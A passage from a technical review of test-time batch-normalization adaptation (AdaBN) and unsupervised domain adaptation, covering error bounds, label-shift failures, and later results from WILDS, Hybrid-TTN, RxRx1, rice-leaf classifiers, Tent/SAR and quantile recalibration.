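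Moving the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. They then match perfectly, but their classes are reversed. At any point, a classifier's answer is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1. AdaBN would do just as badly, because it would move the target down by 2, onto the source, and the classifier that had made no mistakes would then get every target example wrong.

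A more formal justification comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let h be a classifier and h* the classifier with the lowest combined error on source and target, and call that combined error λ. Write ε(h) for the error rate of h and ε(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree. Then

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + |ε_t(h, h*) − ε_s(h, h*)| + λ

Many alignment methods try to make the first two terms on the right small and ignore λ, which nobody can measure without target labels. As Johansson and colleagues pointed out, alignment can increase λ without anyone noticing. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, alignment raises λ from 0 to 1.

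Burns and Steinhardt argue that the bound can be uninformative even when λ is zero. In that case h* makes no mistakes, so disagreeing with h* is the same as being wrong, and ε(h, h*) = ε(h) on both source and target. The bound becomes

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + |ε_t(h) − ε_s(h)|

This is true of any two numbers. If the source error is 5% and the target error is 60%, it reduces to 60 ≤ 5 + 55.

The algebra is correct, and Burns and Steinhardt are probably right that the bound is uninformative in practice, but the triangle inequality alone doesn't prove it. Ben-David and colleagues replace the middle term with the largest such gap for any pair of classifiers in the family. This quantity can be estimated from unlabeled data, because checking whether two classifiers disagree on an image doesn't require a label, and a small value would guarantee a small target error. But a family of neural networks flexible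 enough to make λ tiny can usually also distinguish source images from target images. Some pair of networks will then agree on nearly all the source images and disagree on nearly all the target images, so the bound only guarantees that the error is at most about 100%.

### How far the conclusions reach

The abstract says that the findings call into question AdaBN and unsupervised domain adaptation more broadly, but the experiments tested only AdaBN, on two convolutional architectures. The case against relying on AdaBN is strong, since a user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't rule out those where AdaBN does harm.

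Burns and Steinhardt say that their findings apply directly to correlation alignment (CORAL), which matches covariances as well as variances. They describe it as a post-hoc method that transforms target data to resemble the source. But *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) transforms the source features to resemble the target, then trains a classifier on the result. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) adds a penalty for mismatched covariances while training the network, so that version isn't post-hoc.

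Some of the findings still apply to the original CORAL. It starts by giving both sets of features a mean of zero, the step that caused the damage in the label shift example. It may also have trouble when a class consists of several distinct groups, since *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may not preserve structure beyond covariances. The black border result applies less clearly, because Sun and colleagues used CORAL on features that describe a whole image, so it doesn't pool over positions as batch normalization does.

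The paper offers arguments about methods that retrain the network but no experiments on them. Label shift is a problem for the retraining methods that align features, as Zhao and colleagues and Johansson and colleagues had already shown. But the claim that AdaBN can't repair high-level changes depends on the weights staying fixed, so it doesn't extend to a retrained network, which can learn new features.

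Burns and Steinhardt object to retraining mainly because it is slow. They write that these methods typically train at test time, which takes too long for a self-driving car that has to react immediately. This objection is good when the shift is a surprise but weaker when it is predictable, because a manufacturer could collect snowy footage one winter and retrain before the next. The car would then make predictions as quickly as before. Later researchers ran broad tests of whether such methods help in practice.

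The paper recommends putting more effort into training networks with robust features, through data augmentation or changes in architecture, because no adjustment of activations can recover information a network never learned to extract. Burns and Steinhardt didn't test this recommendation, but other results support it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with color distortion, blur, noise and less severe cropping, and its accuracy on Stylized ImageNet rose from 7.7% to 15.1%, more than twice the gain from AdaBN. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 72.0%. The two approaches can also be combined. Schneider and colleagues had set their ResNet-50 record by recomputing the statistics of a network already trained for robustness.

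## What research from 2021 to 2026 found

### Retraining methods on realistic data

Burns and Steinhardt questioned domain adaptation in general but tested only AdaBN. In December 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues published a broader test, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, which does not cite Burns and Steinhardt. They added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras or tissue slides from a new hospital. They then compared ordinary training on labeled source data with methods that also train on the unlabeled data.

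Two of the methods, the retraining form of CORAL and domain-adversarial training (DANN), align features during training. DANN trains a second classifier to distinguish source features from target features, and trains the network to produce features that this classifier can't tell apart. The table shows how both methods performed on new domains.

| Task and shift | Score | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN |
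|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | macro-F1, % | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Tumors, new hospital | accuracy, % | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| Land use, later years | accuracy in worst region, % | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | average precision, % | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Product reviews, new users | accuracy for 10th-percentile user, % | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

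Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Neither alignment method beat ordinary training on any of the six datasets, though some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

To check their implementations, Sagawa and colleagues also ran a standard test in which a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ordinary training on this test. Researchers had mostly evaluated domain adaptation on this kind of change in style, but success on it did not reliably predict success on other shifts. Burns and Steinhardt had similarly found that AdaBN's success on corrupted images did not reliably carry over to other shifts.

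Unlabeled data did help on two datasets, tumors and land use. SwAV, which trains a network on unlabeled images before it sees any labels, raised tumor accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. Noisy Student, which trains a network on another network's predictions for heavily altered images, reached 86.7%. Neither method forces source and target features to match, so these results support the doubts about alignment but not general pessimism about unlabeled data.

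Data augmentation alone had already raised accuracy at detecting tumors from 70.8% to 82.0%. The augmentation included random color changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain their slides. The gain fits Burns and Steinhardt's advice to train for robust features, although augmentation made no difference to the wealth predictions.

### Adapting only some channels

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to keep AdaBN's benefits while avoiding its failure under label shift. They cite Burns and Steinhardt once, as related work on AdaBN, and credit a 2022 study by Boudiaf and colleagues with noting that label shift can cause failures.

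They began with an experiment much like the one in which Burns and Steinhardt left some layers unadapted. Using a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they recomputed the statistics only up to a chosen layer. Most of the damage from missing classes again came from the late layers. Stopping between the 8th and 15th layers kept much of the benefit on corrupted images and avoided much of the harm. But a user can't know the best stopping point in advance, and different classes affect different channels.

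Their method, Hybrid-TTN, therefore chooses channels individually:

1. Before deployment, pass labeled training images through the network one class at a time. For each channel and class c, compute the squared distance d² = (μ_s − μ_c)² + (σ_s − σ_c)² between the stored statistics and those of the class. A large distance means that the channel's statistics depend heavily on whether that class is present.
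2. At test time, add up each channel's distances over all classes, weighting each class by its estimated share of the target. Begin with equal shares.
3. In each layer, keep the source statistics for the channels with the highest totals and recompute the rest. The proportion of channels that keep their source statistics rises linearly from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.
4. Classify the images, estimate the class shares from the predictions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with these shares to get the final answers.

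The method has no settings to tune, but somebody must compute the distances while the training data are still available. Vianna and colleagues tested it on batches of 500 images, with these accuracies in percent:

| Target images | Source statistics | AdaBN | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class, no corruption | 95.0 | 19.9 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, one class, severity 5 | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
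| CIFAR-10-C, ten classes, severity 5 | 53.1 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, one class, no corruption | 70.8 | 0.8 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet-C, ten classes, severity 5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet-C, 500 classes, severity 5 | 14.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

Hybrid-TTN avoids the collapse on single-class batches, though it still loses 22 points on those from ImageNet. With 500 classes present, its gain is about a third smaller than AdaBN's.

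Most of the protection comes from treating deep layers differently. When Vianna and colleagues chose the channels at random but kept the proportion chosen from each layer unchanged, the loss on uncorrupted single-class CIFAR-10 batches fell from 75 points to 22. Choosing the channels by class sensitivity reduced it to 8.

They also tested the method on a medical problem, diagnosing fatty liver from ultrasound. They trained a network on 7,529 images from one center, 84% of them from patients with the disease, and applied it to images from another institution, where the figure was 69%. AdaBN raised accuracy from 76.5% to 82.1%, while Hybrid-TTN reached only 77.4%. The ranking changed when all the target patients had the same diagnosis:

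| Target patients | Source statistics | AdaBN | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy livers only | 34.6 | 22.7 | 63.6 |
| Fatty livers only | 96.6 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

The unadapted network calls most livers fatty, so it does well on sick patients and badly on healthy ones. Hybrid-TTN diagnoses fatty liver less often, which accounts for much of its gain on healthy patients and its loss on sick ones. It raises average accuracy across the two groups only from 65.6% to 69.4%. AdaBN averages 47.7%, slightly worse than chance, even though it scores 72.2% when each batch contains both groups in equal numbers. AdaBN could therefore help a clinic that submits its scans unsorted but could be useless to one that separates out suspected cases first.

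### A success with cells and a failure with rice

Drug researchers often photograph cells after thousands of different treatments. Small differences between runs of an experiment, such as in temperature or reagents, change how all the cells look. In *RxRx1*, Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) released 125,510 microscope images from 51 runs of one experiment, spaced at least a week apart. A classifier must identify which of 1,108 genetic treatments the cells in an image received. The paper cites Li and colleagues for AdaBN.

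They trained on 33 runs and tested on the other 18. Ordinary batch normalization reached 75.1% accuracy and AdaBN reached 87.1%. When the training images came from all 51 runs, ordinary batch normalization reached 91.1%, so AdaBN closed three quarters of the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar runs.

This dataset nearly meets the condition that makes AdaBN work. By design, every run contains the same treatments, at random positions on the plates, so the class mix hardly changes between runs. The technical differences tend to affect a whole run.

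However, this experiment used AdaBN during training as well as afterward. Each training batch came from a single run, and the network normalized it with that run's statistics. The weights could therefore adjust to this normalization from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much applying AdaBN only after training would improve accuracy.

Sypetkowski and colleagues also tried adversarial alignment, which lowered accuracy to 71.2%. A classifier could identify an image's run from its features 59.2% of the time with the ordinary network, 16.4% with AdaBN and 1.8% with adversarial training, which is about chance. Adversarial training therefore hid the run best but gave the lowest accuracy on new runs. It had probably learned to hide only the runs it trained on, since features from new runs still formed separate groups. AdaBN avoids this problem by computing new statistics for each run.

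Rice farming provides a less favorable case. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, trained networks on one of three collections of leaf photographs and tested them on another, giving six transfers. Three convolutional networks averaged a macro-F1 of 0.436 on the new collection, compared with 0.719 on their own. Paul does not cite Burns and Steinhardt but found a similar failure:

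| Network | Mean change in macro-F1 with AdaBN | Transfers improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.119 | 0 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | 3 of 6 |

The harm tended to be larger when the class proportions of the two collections differed more (rank correlation 0.62 over the 18 results). Paul concludes that label shift explains the failure, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each transfer involves only two or three classes, each either a disease or healthy leaves, and Paul trained each network for this test only once. The 18 results also come from just six pairs of collections, so they are not independent observations of label mismatch, and the reported p-value of 0.009 is probably too low.

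The backgrounds may also have contributed. One collection shows leaves on a white studio background, while the others were photographed in the field, so four of the six transfers involve a large change around the leaf, much like a natural version of the black border. In a separate experiment, Paul blanked out the backgrounds, which raised transfer scores by an average of 0.066, just short of conventional significance. Running AdaBN on those images would have helped separate the two explanations.

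The study is also relevant to the advice to invest in better features. Paul took DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and fitted a simple classifier to its unchanged features. In transfer it scored 0.451, hardly better than the convolutional networks. In 2020, by contrast, pre-training on billions of Instagram images had greatly reduced errors on corrupted images. General-purpose features can evidently help with one shift and not another, although Paul's classifier was trained on a single collection and may have relied on the wrong features. Stronger data augmentation raised scores in 15 of the 18 cases, by 0.070 on average, but Paul does not make clear how it differed from the augmentation used in ordinary training.

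### Mixed shifts, small batches and collapse

Many newer test-time methods start from recomputed statistics and then also change some of the network's parameters. The best known is Tent, which adjusts γ and β after each batch to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

E = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

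In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined such methods under three conditions common in practice: mixed kinds of shift, very small batches, and class proportions that change over time. They argue that each distorts batch normalization's estimates, as the papers of 2020 and 2021 had found for AdaBN.

Niu and colleagues compared three networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The vision transformer uses layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

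| Network and normalization | No adaptation | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | about 47.7 |

With batch normalization, Tent reduces the classifier's accuracy on single images to that of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The transformer improves under the same conditions, but its accuracy falls from 29.9% to 16.5% when 15 kinds of corruption are mixed at this severity. At medium severity, Tent raises the transformer's accuracy on the same mixture from 53.8% to 70.2%.

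These numbers are for Tent, not AdaBN alone, so recomputed statistics account for only part of the harm. The ResNet with group normalization doesn't use batch statistics, yet Tent still lowers its accuracy. Niu and colleagues traced this to a second problem. The easiest way to make every prediction confident is to give every image the same label, and under severe shift the network often does this.

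Their improved method, SAR², ignores images with high entropy, favors parameter settings where small changes have little effect, and penalizes bias toward particular classes. On images sorted by class, it reached 51.7% with the group-normalized ResNet and 64.6% with the transformer.

The same study looked for warning signs that adaptation is going wrong. One of them, called inequity, uses the average of the feature vectors in a batch. If the network treats all classes evenly, this average should not resemble any class in particular, and the classifier should give each of the C classes a probability near 1/C. With p′ for the probabilities it actually gives, inequity is

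I = log C + Σ p′_c log p′_c

Inequity is 0 when all classes have equal probability and log C, where C is the number of classes, when one class gets all the probability. It stayed stable under moderate noise, but under severe noise it grew faster and faster before the network collapsed. Correlations between features rose sharply at the collapse, and the gradients that drive the updates grew sharply before falling almost to zero.

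A system could use such signals to stop adapting in time. An earlier version of the method already restores the original parameters when average entropy becomes suspiciously low. Niu and colleagues also describe another group's tool, TTA-Monitor, which tracks a model's predictive performance during adaptation and raises an alarm when the model risks collapse.

Signals of collapse would not necessarily reveal AdaBN's less obvious failures. The black border hurt performance without any parameter updates, so there was no runaway process to detect. Inequity can also give false alarms. If a wildlife camera records only deer for an hour, the average feature vector should resemble a deer's, even when the network is working perfectly.

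### Models without batch normalization

Layer normalization stores no training statistics, so AdaBN has nothing to replace in a transformer that uses layer normalization. Aligning the transformer's features therefore requires an extra step that changes the activations. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) adds such a step after the normalization layers and matches each channel's whole distribution, not just its mean and variance.

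Before deployment, they pass 10,000 training images through the network and record the percentiles of every channel's activations. At test time they compute the same percentiles on a batch of target images. An activation at the 30th percentile of the target batch then receives the value of the 30th percentile in training, with straight-line interpolation between neighboring percentiles:

x̃ = p_j^s + (x − p_j^t) · (p_{j+1}^s − p_j^s) / (p_{j+1}^t − p_j^t)

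Here x lies between the jth and (j+1)th target percentiles, p_j^t and p_{j+1}^t, and p^s denotes the training percentiles. Small batches rarely contain the most extreme values, so Mehrbod and colleagues estimate the ends of the training distribution by averaging over 1,000 samples of 100.

AdaBN exactly undoes only shifts of the form ax + b, but matching percentiles undoes any strictly increasing shift, because such a shift changes the values but not their order. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2 and 3 in training and a shift squares them to 1, 4 and 9. Matching the mean and variance gives about 1.09, 1.84 and 3.07, while matching percentiles restores 1, 2 and 3. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both distributions, a network with one hidden layer and, as with AdaBN, the same mix of images in source and target.

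On ImageNet-C at medium severity, with batches of 128, the average accuracies in percent were:

| Network | No adaptation | Mean and variance | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 41.6 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 55.7 | not applicable | 58.1 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on a larger collection | 60.0 | not applicable | 63.8 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7 | not applicable | 52.7 |

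Alignment can therefore help transformers, including one with broad pre-training, but the gains are much smaller than AdaBN's on the batch-normalized ResNet. Where both kinds of alignment are possible, aligning the full distribution adds only 1.3 points to the 11.5 gained by aligning the mean and variance. It also does worse on some corruptions. Accuracy on out-of-focus images falls from 38.0% to 35.1% with the batch-normalized ResNet, and accuracy on images with Gaussian noise falls by a similar amount with group normalization.

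All the datasets in these experiments are corruption benchmarks, where alignment already worked well, so they don't test whether matching more than the mean and variance helps with new objects, viewpoints or class proportions. Under label shift, it could even make matters worse. In the earlier frog example, AdaBN gave every image in an all-frog target the channel's average value. Matching percentiles would instead spread the images' values over the training distribution, where only one image in ten showed a frog, so about nine frogs in ten would receive the value that normally means there is no frog.
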